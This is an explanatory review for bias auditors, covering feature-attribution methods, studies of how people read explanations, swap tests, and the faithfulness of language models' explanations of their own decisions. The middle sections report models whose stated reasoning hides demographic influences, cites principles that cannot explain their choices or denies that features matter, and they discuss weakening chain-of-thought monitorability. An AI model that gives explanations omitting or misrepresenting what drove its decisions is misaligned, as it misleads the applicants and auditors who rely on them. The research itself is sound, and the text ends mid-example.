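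No method scored above 0.38 on the silhouettes, on a scale where 1 means that a method divides importance exactly as the ground truth does. LIME and KernelSHAP, the query-based version of SHAP, separated the bird from the background well but assigned the wrong importance to its parts. RISE, a black-box method that hides random sections of the input, had the best score on the outlines, 0.52. KernelSHAP scored 0.007, but it treated each of up to 1,251 points as a separate feature and used a small set of reference cases, so its score is weak evidence of how it performs with better settings.

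In the table test, plain gradients scored 0.98, LIME 0.56 and KernelSHAP 0.60. The ground truth was the change in output when one feature fell by a hundredth of its range. A gradient measures almost exactly that, whereas KernelSHAP compares the case with an input of zeros, so KernelSHAP's low score reflects this difference in what it measures as much as any inaccuracy. With only three features, an auditor could also get the ground truth directly from four queries.

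### From planted features to ordinary models

A planted signal is usually compact and has a large effect on the prediction. The patch on the chest X-rays determined every prediction, and the tag changed the class at least 85 per cent of the time. But an ordinary lending model may combine dozens of weak, correlated features, several of them proxies for the same trait. None of these experiments measures how well a method would find that pattern. Adebayo and colleagues also confirmed only that their normal models ignored three particular signals, so those models could have relied on some other accidental clue.

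A method that finds a planted signal may still miss features that are harder to see. Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions and cancerous cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so a map that follows brightness and edges would look accurate for the wrong reason. Failures in these experiments show that a method can mislead on a working network, but they don't give an error rate for other networks, and most come from tests on images. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

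*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb, 2026) tested SHAP and LIME on ordinary data with nothing planted in it. Metamorphic testing is a software engineering technique for programs whose correct output nobody knows. Testers change the input and check whether the output changes as it should. Here, for example, shifting a high-scoring feature should move the prediction more than shifting a low-scoring one by the same amount.

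Spieker and colleagues trained 85 models on California house prices and 85 on the quality ratings of red wines. They kept the 16 house-price models and 27 wine models whose error was within 15 per cent of the best, and tested 50 cases from each dataset. On house prices, the feature ranked highest by SHAP moved the prediction more than the one ranked lowest 94 per cent of the time, and LIME did equally well. On wine, which has eleven correlated chemical measurements, SHAP's rankings were right 74 per cent of the time and LIME's 80 per cent. The correlation between a feature's score and its effect was between 0.63 and 0.71 for house prices and about 0.3 for wine, compared with 0 for random scores. Both methods therefore gave information about the models, though much less on wine.

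Spieker and colleagues also shifted the features with scores near zero, which are supposed to be irrelevant. For between 26 and 33 per cent of these features, the shift changed the prediction or the explanation by more than a set tolerance. With random scores, the figure was 100 per cent. The share that affected the prediction may be lower, because the count includes features that changed only the explanation. The result also depends on the size of the shift, which they chose from preliminary trials, and some shifts may have produced unrealistic houses or wines.

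Their comparison of models matters to an auditor choosing between two systems. In 10 to 12 per cent of the pairs of similarly accurate models, SHAP ranked a different feature first for each model. If the models really worked differently, each should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was, but this was not true in 66 to 76 per cent of these disagreements.

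## Language models' explanations of their own decisions

LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions with numbers. A large language model, a system that generates text, can also explain its decisions in words. An auditor can ask the model why it refused an applicant, or have it write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it decides. Both are model outputs, so an auditor needs only black-box access to collect them.

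An explanation written after a decision cannot have caused it. The model produces the explanation the same way it produces any other text, and it has learned from many examples of people justifying their choices. Recruiters usually cite skills and experience, so an explanation of a hiring decision that cites them will sound right whatever led to the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that these explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that models may give coherent but misleading reasons because they tend to agree with the user or make things up.

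Reasoning written before a decision can affect it, because each new word depends on the text so far. But the reasoning may leave out some of what the model uses. When a model reasons about a résumé before making a decision, the résumé is still part of its input, so the candidate's name can influence the decision directly or influence which strengths and weaknesses the reasoning discusses. An explanation given after the decision can also omit reasoning that affected it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning. One insertion, for example, gave a reason to avoid mentioning Einstein where his name would be expected in the answer. The insertions changed the models' answers, but the models did not report this influence.

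### Changing an input and reading the reasons

The standard way to test faithfulness is to change one input, check whether the decision changes, and see whether the stated reasons mention that input. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. They then swapped the candidates' sexes and kept their ages, skills and personalities the same. GPT-3.5 chose the younger candidate, now a man, only 30 per cent of the time. Its explanations often cited age, skills and traits but never mentioned sex.

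The repeated trials matter because a language model can give different answers to the same question. *From Plausible to Actionable* criticises tests that treat a single run as conclusive, since the explanation may change as well as the answer.

Turpin and colleagues were among the first to document unfaithful explanations from language models, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). One of their tasks used ambiguous questions about two people from different social groups. They added weak evidence, such as what each person was doing, that could make either one a slightly more plausible answer. A model that relied on a stereotype could then cite this evidence instead. According to Matton and colleagues, the explanations did mask social bias in this way.

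In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues extended the test to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. They added hints to questions and checked whether the reasoning mentioned them. *Lie to Me* (2026) follows their design, with six kinds of hint. These include an answer attributed to a Stanford professor, a statement that the model chose the answer in an earlier conversation, and an answer key in data attached to the question. Each hint points to a wrong answer, chosen at random from the three available. If a model switches to that answer when the hint is added, the hint is the likely cause, and reasoning that doesn't mention the hint omits that likely cause.

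Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) object in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests become less useful as models improve. A model that ignores the hint has nothing to disclose, so the test gives no information about its other explanations. Hints are also unlike anything in an ordinary loan or job application. Experiments that change features found in real applications are more relevant to a bias audit.

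### Hiring, lending and admissions

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real résumés and changed the signals of race and sex, such as the candidate's name. The models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and several open models, and all had instructions not to discriminate. With a short, generic prompt, interview rates hardly differed between groups. When Karvonen and Marks added details about a real company or told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates.

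A keyword search and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or sex in the written justifications of three commercial models, in the conditions that produced significant gaps between demographic groups. A further test used Claude 4 Sonnet with extended reasoning, in a setting where it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Changing the demographic signal changed the decision for 63 résumés, and the model's reasoning did not acknowledge this in any of them.

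Asking for reasons can also change the decisions. When the prompt described the company Meta, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points if they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models had to reason first, but returned when the prompt also required a candidate in the top 10 per cent. If a company uses a model without asking for reasons, an auditor who asks for them may be testing a different decision process.

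Karvonen and Marks chose the features to test, but Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated that choice in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. In their method, one language model reads a few applications, proposes features that might matter, and edits applications to add or remove each one. They tested seven models on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. They flagged a feature if it had a statistically significant effect on a model's decisions and the model cited it in its reasoning for at most 30 per cent of the pairs of applications where the decision changed. Repeating the feature as a fact about the applicant did not count as citing it.

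These are some of the larger effects they flagged.

| Task | Model | Applications it accepted more often | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | QwQ-32B | From Black candidates | 5.1 |
| Hiring | Claude Sonnet 4 | From women | 5.1 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | From ethnic minorities | 6.0 |
| Loans | Claude Sonnet 4 | From religious minorities | 3.7 |
| Loans | Gemma 3 27B | Showing proficiency in English | 4.8 |
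| University admissions | QwQ-32B | From women | 6.0 |
| University admissions | Gemma 3 12B | With names that do not sound White | 5.8 |

Every flagged effect of sex favoured women, and every flagged effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities. About a third of all flagged effects had 95 per cent confidence intervals that included zero, so the overall pattern is better supported than any single small effect.

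Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other. Its reasoning discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, but treated it as decisive in the refusal and outweighed by other strengths in the approval. Across all the pairs where the decision changed along with religion, the reasoning cited religion 12.4 per cent of the time.

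That percentage needs careful interpretation, because some decisions would have changed by chance. A gap of 3.7 points over 2,500 applications is a net difference of about 92 decisions. The reported significance level implies about 350 changed decisions in total, roughly 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If chance caused many of these changes, religion was correctly left out of the reasoning in those cases. But the reasoning mentioned religion in only 12.4 per cent of the 350, or about 43 decisions. Even if all 43 were among the 92 that chance does not explain, religion would still be missing from the reasoning for about half of the 92.

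Arcuschin and colleagues also tested their method on known preferences by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour particular features and either hide this or state it openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and flagged none of the 40 open ones. The method cannot find a feature that no person or model has proposed.

Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, studied reasons in the form that US mortgage lenders report them. They took real applications that lenders had refused and gave four small open models two versions of each, with the same loan and applicant finances. The versions differed only in the neighbourhood's income relative to the surrounding area and the share of its residents who belonged to minorities. They matched each minority neighbourhood to a mostly White one with a similar relative income.

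Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7 per cent of applications, compared with 34.0 per cent for the matched White neighbourhoods. Instructions to ignore the neighbourhood did not reliably reduce the gaps and sometimes widened them.

The models had to pick their reasons from nine standard codes, such as credit history or insufficient cash. Only "other" could cover the neighbourhood, so the experiment cannot show whether the models would have disclosed its influence. But the stated reasons did depend on the neighbourhood. When a model refused both versions of an application, it usually gave more reasons for the one with the minority neighbourhood. For Mistral-7B, the difference was significant in 12 of the 15 combinations of state and ethnic group,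 although its refusal rates barely differed. An audit that compared only approvals would have missed this, and an applicant might have tried to fix problems that the model would not have cited for another address.

### Omitted causes and false ones

An explanation can leave out a cause without giving a false one. If changing a name alters decisions across many applications but names never appear in the reasoning, the reasoning is incomplete. The reasons it does give may still be true, since both race and experience can affect a decision. To show that a stated reason is false, a researcher has to change it and find that the decision stays the same. Even this test can mislead when two reasons are each sufficient, as with the applicant and guarantor in the first section, because changing only one leaves the decision the same even though citing either would be fair.

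Matton and colleagues look for both faults by measuring two quantities for each concept in a question, such as a person's age or wealth. The causal effect (CE) of a concept $C$ is how much the distribution of the model's answers $Y$ shifts when the concept changes from its value $c$ to another value $c'$, averaged over the set $\mathbb{C}'$ of alternative values:

$$\text{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{C}'|}\sum_{c' \in \mathbb{C}'} D_{KL}\left(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\right)$$

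Here $x$ is the original question, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 when they are the same. The explanation-implied effect (EE) is the share of explanations that present the concept as an influence. A model's faithfulness on a question is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts, so 1 is the best possible score.

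One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements while the rich man checks the oven. The model must say which man is generally incompetent or answer that this is undetermined.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: CE | GPT-3.5: EE | GPT-4o: CE | GPT-4o: EE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: CE | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: EE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
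| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| The event they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

GPT-3.5's explanations mentioned what the men were doing but almost always omitted their wealth, although both affected its answers. GPT-4o nearly always answered "undetermined", and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions but not their wealth. This reason was misleading because the ambiguity alone was not enough to produce that answer. When Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth and left the actions unchanged, GPT-4o often chose the man who had asked for help. The researchers suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid such judgements when a question mentions social groups.

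Across 30 questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 for faithfulness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56. With so few questions, the uncertainty ranges overlap heavily. The ranking would also be a poor guide for choosing a model, because GPT-3.5's explanations hid social bias more often, while GPT-4o's more often hid the apparent effect of safety training.

All three models scored lower on 30 medical exam questions, between 0.30 and 0.50. In one case, a patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

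When a model explains a decision by citing a principle, that explanation can be false too. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The principle calls for continuing straight in both versions, so it cannot explain the two choices.

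A model can also mention a feature and deny that it matters. Grok 4.1 Fast referred to applicants' demographics far more often than the other models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5 per cent of its responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, it described such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count this as disclosure, because an auditor reading the reasoning would see the feature. But if the feature does affect the decision, the denial is false, and an auditor who believed it would be worse off than one who had read nothing about race.

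### Evidence that stated reasons are informative

Readers can still learn a good deal about a model from an incomplete explanation. Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help an observer predict a model's answers in similar cases. They used 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. The observers were five other language models. Each saw a case and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to another real case from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. It made one prediction with the model's explanation and one without.

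The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalised simulatability gain (NSG) measures how much explanations reduce observers' errors in predicting a model's decisions. If observers are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the NSG is 9/30, or 30 per cent. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them.

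Any sensible explanation of the case might provide part of this benefit. To check, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. In all five families, a model's own explanations did better, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. This is evidence that models have access to some information about their own decisions that outsiders lack, but most of the gain did not depend on that information.

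In the income dataset, which is more relevant to bias, changes in education or occupation made an explanation more likely to mislead the observers, but changes in race, sex or age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the errors they found mostly reflect the difficulty of describing how a model weighs important features, rather than an attempt to hide social bias.

Their results are compatible with the undisclosed effects in hiring and lending. Suppose that changing an applicant's race alters 4 decisions in 100. An explanation that omits race but describes everything else perfectly will still let a reader predict the other 96. The omission barely lowers an average measure of prediction, although a regulator might consider the effect of race the most important fact about the model. The gain was also smaller on moral dilemmas (6.0 per cent) than on diabetes cases (42.8 per cent), so a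 good score on one kind of decision does not imply a good score on another.

Written reasoning is more likely to be informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Karvonen and Marks suggest this explains why résumé screening produced no disclosures. A model can screen a résumé without working through steps, so its written reasoning can be a justification that plays little part in the decision. On a hard problem, the model may have to write down intermediate results and use them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that reading this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour can be far more effective than looking only at a model's actions and final answers. However, even reasoning that the model needs can omit other influences on its answer.

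Newer models need to write down less of their reasoning. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. The institute's report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening, some faster than expected. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a similar assessment from OpenAI, which links the decline to growing capability. This weakens the main reason to expect that a model's written reasoning on a difficult task contains what led to its answer, a reason that never applied to most decisions about a résumé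 or a loan application.

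## Studies of how people read explanations

Mayne and colleagues used language models as the readers of explanations. Human readers bring their own assumptions and can draw false conclusions even from an accurate explanation. Three errors matter most to an auditor. A reader may trust a wrong attribution, such as a chart that shows district as an important feature when the lender's model ignores it. A reader may also mistake an effect on the model's output for a cause in the world. If another lender's model does use district, an accurate explanation might state that entering a different district on the form would lower the risk score, and the reader might infer that moving house makes people more likely to repay. Finally, a reader may assume that a feature played no part because the explanation omits it. A chart that doesn't mention ethnicity can look like evidence of equal treatment even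 if district is a proxy for ethnicity.

Researchers have measured what people believe after reading an explanation, how much they trust the model, and what they decide. A change in one of these doesn't always come with a change in the others. The stakes in the experiments below were low because participants earned a small payment or a gift card, and their choices affected no real applicant or patient.

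### Trusting a misleading explanation

In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company and surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Both groups examined models that predicted whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than \$50,000. Some participants saw SHAP charts for a model built from decision trees. The others saw charts of a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its charts show exactly what the model does.

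In the survey, about half of the participants saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, which shows that they paid some attention to the charts. But they were no less confident in the explanations, and they rated the model just as ready for deployment. One of them looked at a shuffled SHAP chart, made up a story about education, marriage and race to explain it, and concluded that it "makes actual sense".

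The deployment ratings are limited evidence of misplaced trust, because the models were about 90 per cent accurate and some participants relied on the performance figures instead of the charts. Others trusted the tools because of their reputation, including one of the 11 data scientists, who reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Participants who used the GAM read their charts more accurately than those who used SHAP and found the work less demanding, although the two tools explained different models.

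Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations would lead people to reject a model that relied on a spurious signal. Their 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV's scores for named concepts, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the predictions. The median ratings were as follows.

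| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group conclusively rejected the faulty models without a warning, and only the TCAV users did so when warned. This may be because TCAV gives a score for each named concept. Someone who suspects that a model relies on a hospital-style tag can look up the tag's score, whereas someone reading a map has to interpret a bright patch.

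Among people who had received no warning, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave faulty models a median rating of 3, one point lower than normal models, while those who saw only predictions rated both the same. However, 3 is a neutral rating, and an auditor who feels neutral about a faulty model may still approve it. The warning alone didn't help, because among people who saw no explanation, it lowered the median for normal models but left the median for faulty ones at 4. Medians on a five-point scale are coarse, so they could hide smaller differences between the groups.

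### Choosing between explanations that disagree

A practitioner who doubts an explanation can compare it with one from another method. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores from different methods could not be compared, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs. One had seen two explanations disagree on whether a bankruptcy counted for or against a loan refusal.

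Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into measures. The simplest is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations, $E_a$ and $E_b$, have in common:

$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a) \cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

One study compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on tables, news text and photographs, measuring how many top features each pair of methods shared. Stricter versions of the measure count a feature only if both methods also give it the same rank, the same sign or both. One table covered 4,937 criminal defendants and their risk scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. For a neural network trained on these data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants, meaning that they ranked the features in partly opposite orders. On news text, most pairs agreed on the word and its rank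 for fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words.

Feature agreement was higher on the COMPAS data, but this is little evidence about the methods because the data have only seven features. Any two lists of five features must share at least three, and two random lists would share 71 per cent on average. Agreement also depends on the unit of explanation. The rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90 when the methods scored large segments of photographs, while those from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

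The researchers then showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose KernelSHAP most often, picking it in 67 per cent of the disagreements that involved it, and picked Gradient × Input, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, in 7 per cent. About a third of the reasons participants gave concerned a method's theory or how recently its paper had appeared, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched their intuition. Nearly a quarter were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

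Choosing by intuition is risky in a bias audit, because an auditor who doesn't expect a model to use race may dismiss the explanation that attributes a decision to race and keep the one that attributes it to income. The study measured stated preferences and had no correct answer to compare them with, so it can't show how often participants chose badly. It also provides little evidence about everyday practice. Krishna and colleagues report that 86 per cent of responses described arbitrary rules of thumb or no way of resolving disagreements between explanations, but this figure comes from the 14 participants who had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven used personal rules, five had no method, and two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

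Two explanation methods can disagree without either having failed, since methods such as gradients and SHAP measure different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. Practitioners would then not have to choose between methods, but agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness, because methods that share an assumption can make the same mistake.

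### Mistaking the model's behaviour for a fact about the world

Kaur and colleagues planted faults in the census data before showing the models to the 11 data scientists. For one fault, they changed the recorded age of 10 per cent of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if someone had filled in missing values. The predictions then spiked at 38, but only four of the 11 noticed a problem. One who used the GAM saw the spike and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart was accurate about the model, but it was a mistake to treat the spike as evidence of how much 38-year-olds earn. The participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

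Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, tested this kind of error directly, with 93 people from the UK and Ireland in one experiment and 271 in another. They asked participants to advise Tom, a friend who wanted a higher salary, about nine factors. Some were plausible causes of a high salary, such as an advanced degree, some were more likely to be effects of a high salary, such as a penthouse apartment, and others seemed irrelevant, such as an office plant.

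A control group considered the factors without hearing about any AI system. A prediction group learned that a system used these factors and had predicted a salary below £30,000 for Tom. An explanation group also read a counterfactual explanation for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant. Tešić and Hahn wrote these for an imaginary system, so the explanations were true by definition.

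Participants gave three ratings from 0 to 100 for each factor. They rated whether people with the factor tend to earn more, which measures belief in a correlation, and how confident they were in that answer. They also rated whether they would recommend that Tom acquire the factor to earn more, which Tešić and Hahn used as a measure of causal belief. In the first experiment, the explanation group gave stronger recommendations than the prediction group (p < 0.001), but its belief in the correlations was not significantly higher (p = 0.36). The second experiment showed the same pattern. Recommendations about degrees and job sectors hardly changed, probably because people already believed that these affect pay.

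The effect in the first experiment was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in ratings. Participants' recommendations may also overstate how much their beliefs changed. An office plant is cheap, so someone could suggest buying one just in case it helps, and a participant who consults a system on a friend's behalf may assume that its explanations are meant as advice. Even so, a refused applicant is in much the same position as Tom, because lenders and researchers often present counterfactuals as guidance on what to change.

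In the second experiment, about half of the participants in each group read a warning that a factor's correlation with higher pay doesn't mean it causes higher pay. For the prediction and explanation groups, the warning added that AI systems learn correlations, and for the explanation group it also said that the explanations describe correlations. The warning lowered the explanation group's recommendations (p = 0.01) to a level not significantly different from the prediction group's. Participants saw it at the start and again before the questions on each factor, so a single line at the bottom of a refusal letter might have less effect.

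### Mistaking a missing feature for an unused one

In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, one participant looked at a SHAP chart and concluded that the model wasn't "very much impacted by ethnicity or gender bias". The chart could show only how much credit the ethnicity and gender columns received, but the data also included marital status and occupation, either of which could carry information about gender.

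Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested how such readings affect decisions. They asked 600 lay people to judge from 14 short biographies whether each person was a professor or a teacher, and paid a bonus for accuracy. Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. One group saw no explanations, and the other two each saw the biographies with LIME's highlighting for a different model. One model used only job-related words, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten", and the other used only words that predict gender, such as pronouns, "husband" and "dance".

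The researchers chose biographies for which the two models agreed and every wrong recommendation followed a stereotype.

| | Recommendation: professor | Recommendation: teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Women professors | 1 | 3 |
| Men professors | 3 | 0 |
| Women teachers | 0 | 3 |
| Men teachers | 3 | 1 |

Participants whose explanations highlighted gendered words rated the system as less fair and overrode it more often than those whose explanations highlighted job-related words. Gallaga, in *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports a difference in override rates of 4.5 percentage points, or less than one extra override per person over 14 biographies. Neither kind of explanation helped people tell right recommendations from wrong ones, and accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

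The explanations did affect which mistakes people made. Schoeffer and colleagues measured unfairness by the gap between women's and men's error rates within each occupation. Compared with no explanation, highlighting gendered words narrowed the gaps, because people overrode stereotyped recommendations whether or not these were correct. Highlighting job-related words widened the gaps. The job-related explanations were accurate, since the model they described didn't use the gendered words, but they made recommendations with the same stereotyped errors look trustworthy.

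A narrower gap between the error rates for women and men doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. Someone who follows every recommendation misclassifies three of the four women professors and none of the three men, a gap of 75 percentage points. Correcting one of the women reduces the gap to 50 points. Wrongly changing one of the men to "teacher" instead reduces it more, to about 42 points, because the men's error rate rises from zero to a third.

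Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied proxies in simulated lending. Their 350 US participants predicted whether applicants would repay small loans on time, with help from a model deliberately biased against women. The model predicted timely repayment for 60 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.67, which is below the 0.8 that US guidance treats as a warning sign of discrimination. One version of the model used the applicant's gender, and the other used the applicant's college, with attendance at a women's college lowering the prediction. Some participants saw a faithful explanation, a chart of the actual contributions of five ordinary features and the biased one.

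Participants judged ten applicants and rated the system's fairness. The researchers then disclosed that the model had favoured men, and told some participants in the college version which colleges had mostly women students. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows the effects on perceived unfairness and on the ratio between women's and men's acceptance rates in the participants' own decisions.

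| What participants received | Model uses gender | Model uses college |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, before any disclosure | Noticed unfairness more; decisions less equal | No significant change in perception; decisions less equal |
| Disclosure of the bias, no explanations | No significant change | No significant change |
| Disclosure of the bias and the link between college and gender, no explanations | Not tested | Noticed unfairness more; no significant change in equality |
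| Disclosure together with explanations | No significant change in perception or equality | Noticed unfairness more; decisions more equal |

Explanations helped participants notice the model's bias when the chart listed gender, but not when it listed a college instead. In both cases, the explanations led participants to accept fewer women, even when they had recognised that the model was unfair. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues suggest that the charts helped people rationalise the model's decisions. Accuracy also rose, but the researchers had constructed the data so that women repaid late more often, which meant that following the bias improved accuracy.

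Schoeffer and colleagues found that visible use of gender made decisions more equal, but in the lending experiment it made them less equal. This may be because a biography gives readers more grounds of their own for disagreeing with a recommendation than a loan profile with a handful of features does. In both studies, a questionnaire about perceived fairness would have predicted people's decisions poorly.

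### Experiments in which explanations helped

In the lending study, explanations helped most when participants also had the facts needed to interpret them. Participants who knew about the bias and could see how much each college counted accepted more applicants from the disadvantaged group. Practice may have contributed, since everyone received some disclosure before the second round, so no group simply repeated the task. But the groups without explanations also had a second round, and their decisions became no more equal. An auditor who can only query the model would need data from elsewhere to learn which colleges are linked to gender.

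*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a slight improvement in simulated parole decisions when participants saw explanations based on a fairness criterion. The explanations did not significantly reduce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation too readily. Participants appeared to shift towards the values in the explanation, so the result depends on who chooses the criterion. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports benefits from counterfactual explanations that use intervals. On average, men understood the model less well than women and relied on it less, although the researchers hadn't designed the experiment to compare the sexes. Better understanding helps auditors, but greater trust is an improvement only if the model is trustworthy.

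Gains in accuracy also need careful interpretation. According to Schoeffer and colleagues, a review of earlier experiments found no significant benefit from explanations in most of them, though Lai and Tan (2019) found a large one when people tried to detect deception. If people are right 60 per cent of the time alone and the model is right 85 per cent of the time, an explanation that merely persuades them to copy the model will raise their accuracy to 85 per cent. But it won't help an auditor, who needs to find the model's mistakes.

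Goyal, Baumler and colleagues cite an experiment by Dodge and colleagues (2019) in which explanations of individual decisions, such as those showing the outcomes for similar people, helped participants spot differences in fairness between cases. General descriptions of how the model weighed its features made participants more confident that they understood the model and more likely to consider it fair.

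## Bias tests that change a protected attribute

An auditor can look for bias without relying on explanations at all. In a swap test, the auditor prepares two versions of the same input that differ only in the signals of a protected attribute, such as the name at the top of a résumé, and compares the outputs. The score is the average difference over many inputs:

$$\text{swap score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x_i^{A}) - f(x_i^{B})\right]$$

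Here $f$ is the model's output, $x_i^{A}$ and $x_i^{B}$ are the two versions of input $i$, and $n$ is the number of pairs. If the output is a decision coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, only the pairs with different decisions affect the score. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 24,024 pairs of job applications, one with a distinctively White name and one with a distinctively Black name. The model called back only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443. The score is (953 − 443)/24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. If neither set of names had an advantage, the 1,396 pairs with different decisions should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would almost never occur by chance.

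A swap test is an experiment on the model that needs only black-box access. The auditor decides which version of the text the model receives and keeps the rest of the text the same, so if the model's outputs keep differing when the test is repeated, the changed text caused the difference. Experiments on human employers are less direct, because an employer who received the same application twice under two names would notice.

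The guarantee depends on the versions matching in everything except the protected attribute. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, describe a mistake of this kind in their own work. In one part of their test, the Black and White names appeared on different job applications, and Black names seemed to lose 0.32 points on a five-point scale when the rating instructions were reworded. On the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

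### No swap effect and a large gap

Suppose a hiring model rejects everyone who has had a career break and accepts everyone else. If 100 women and 100 men apply, 60 of the women and 10 of the men have had a break.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Career break, rejected | 60 | 10 |
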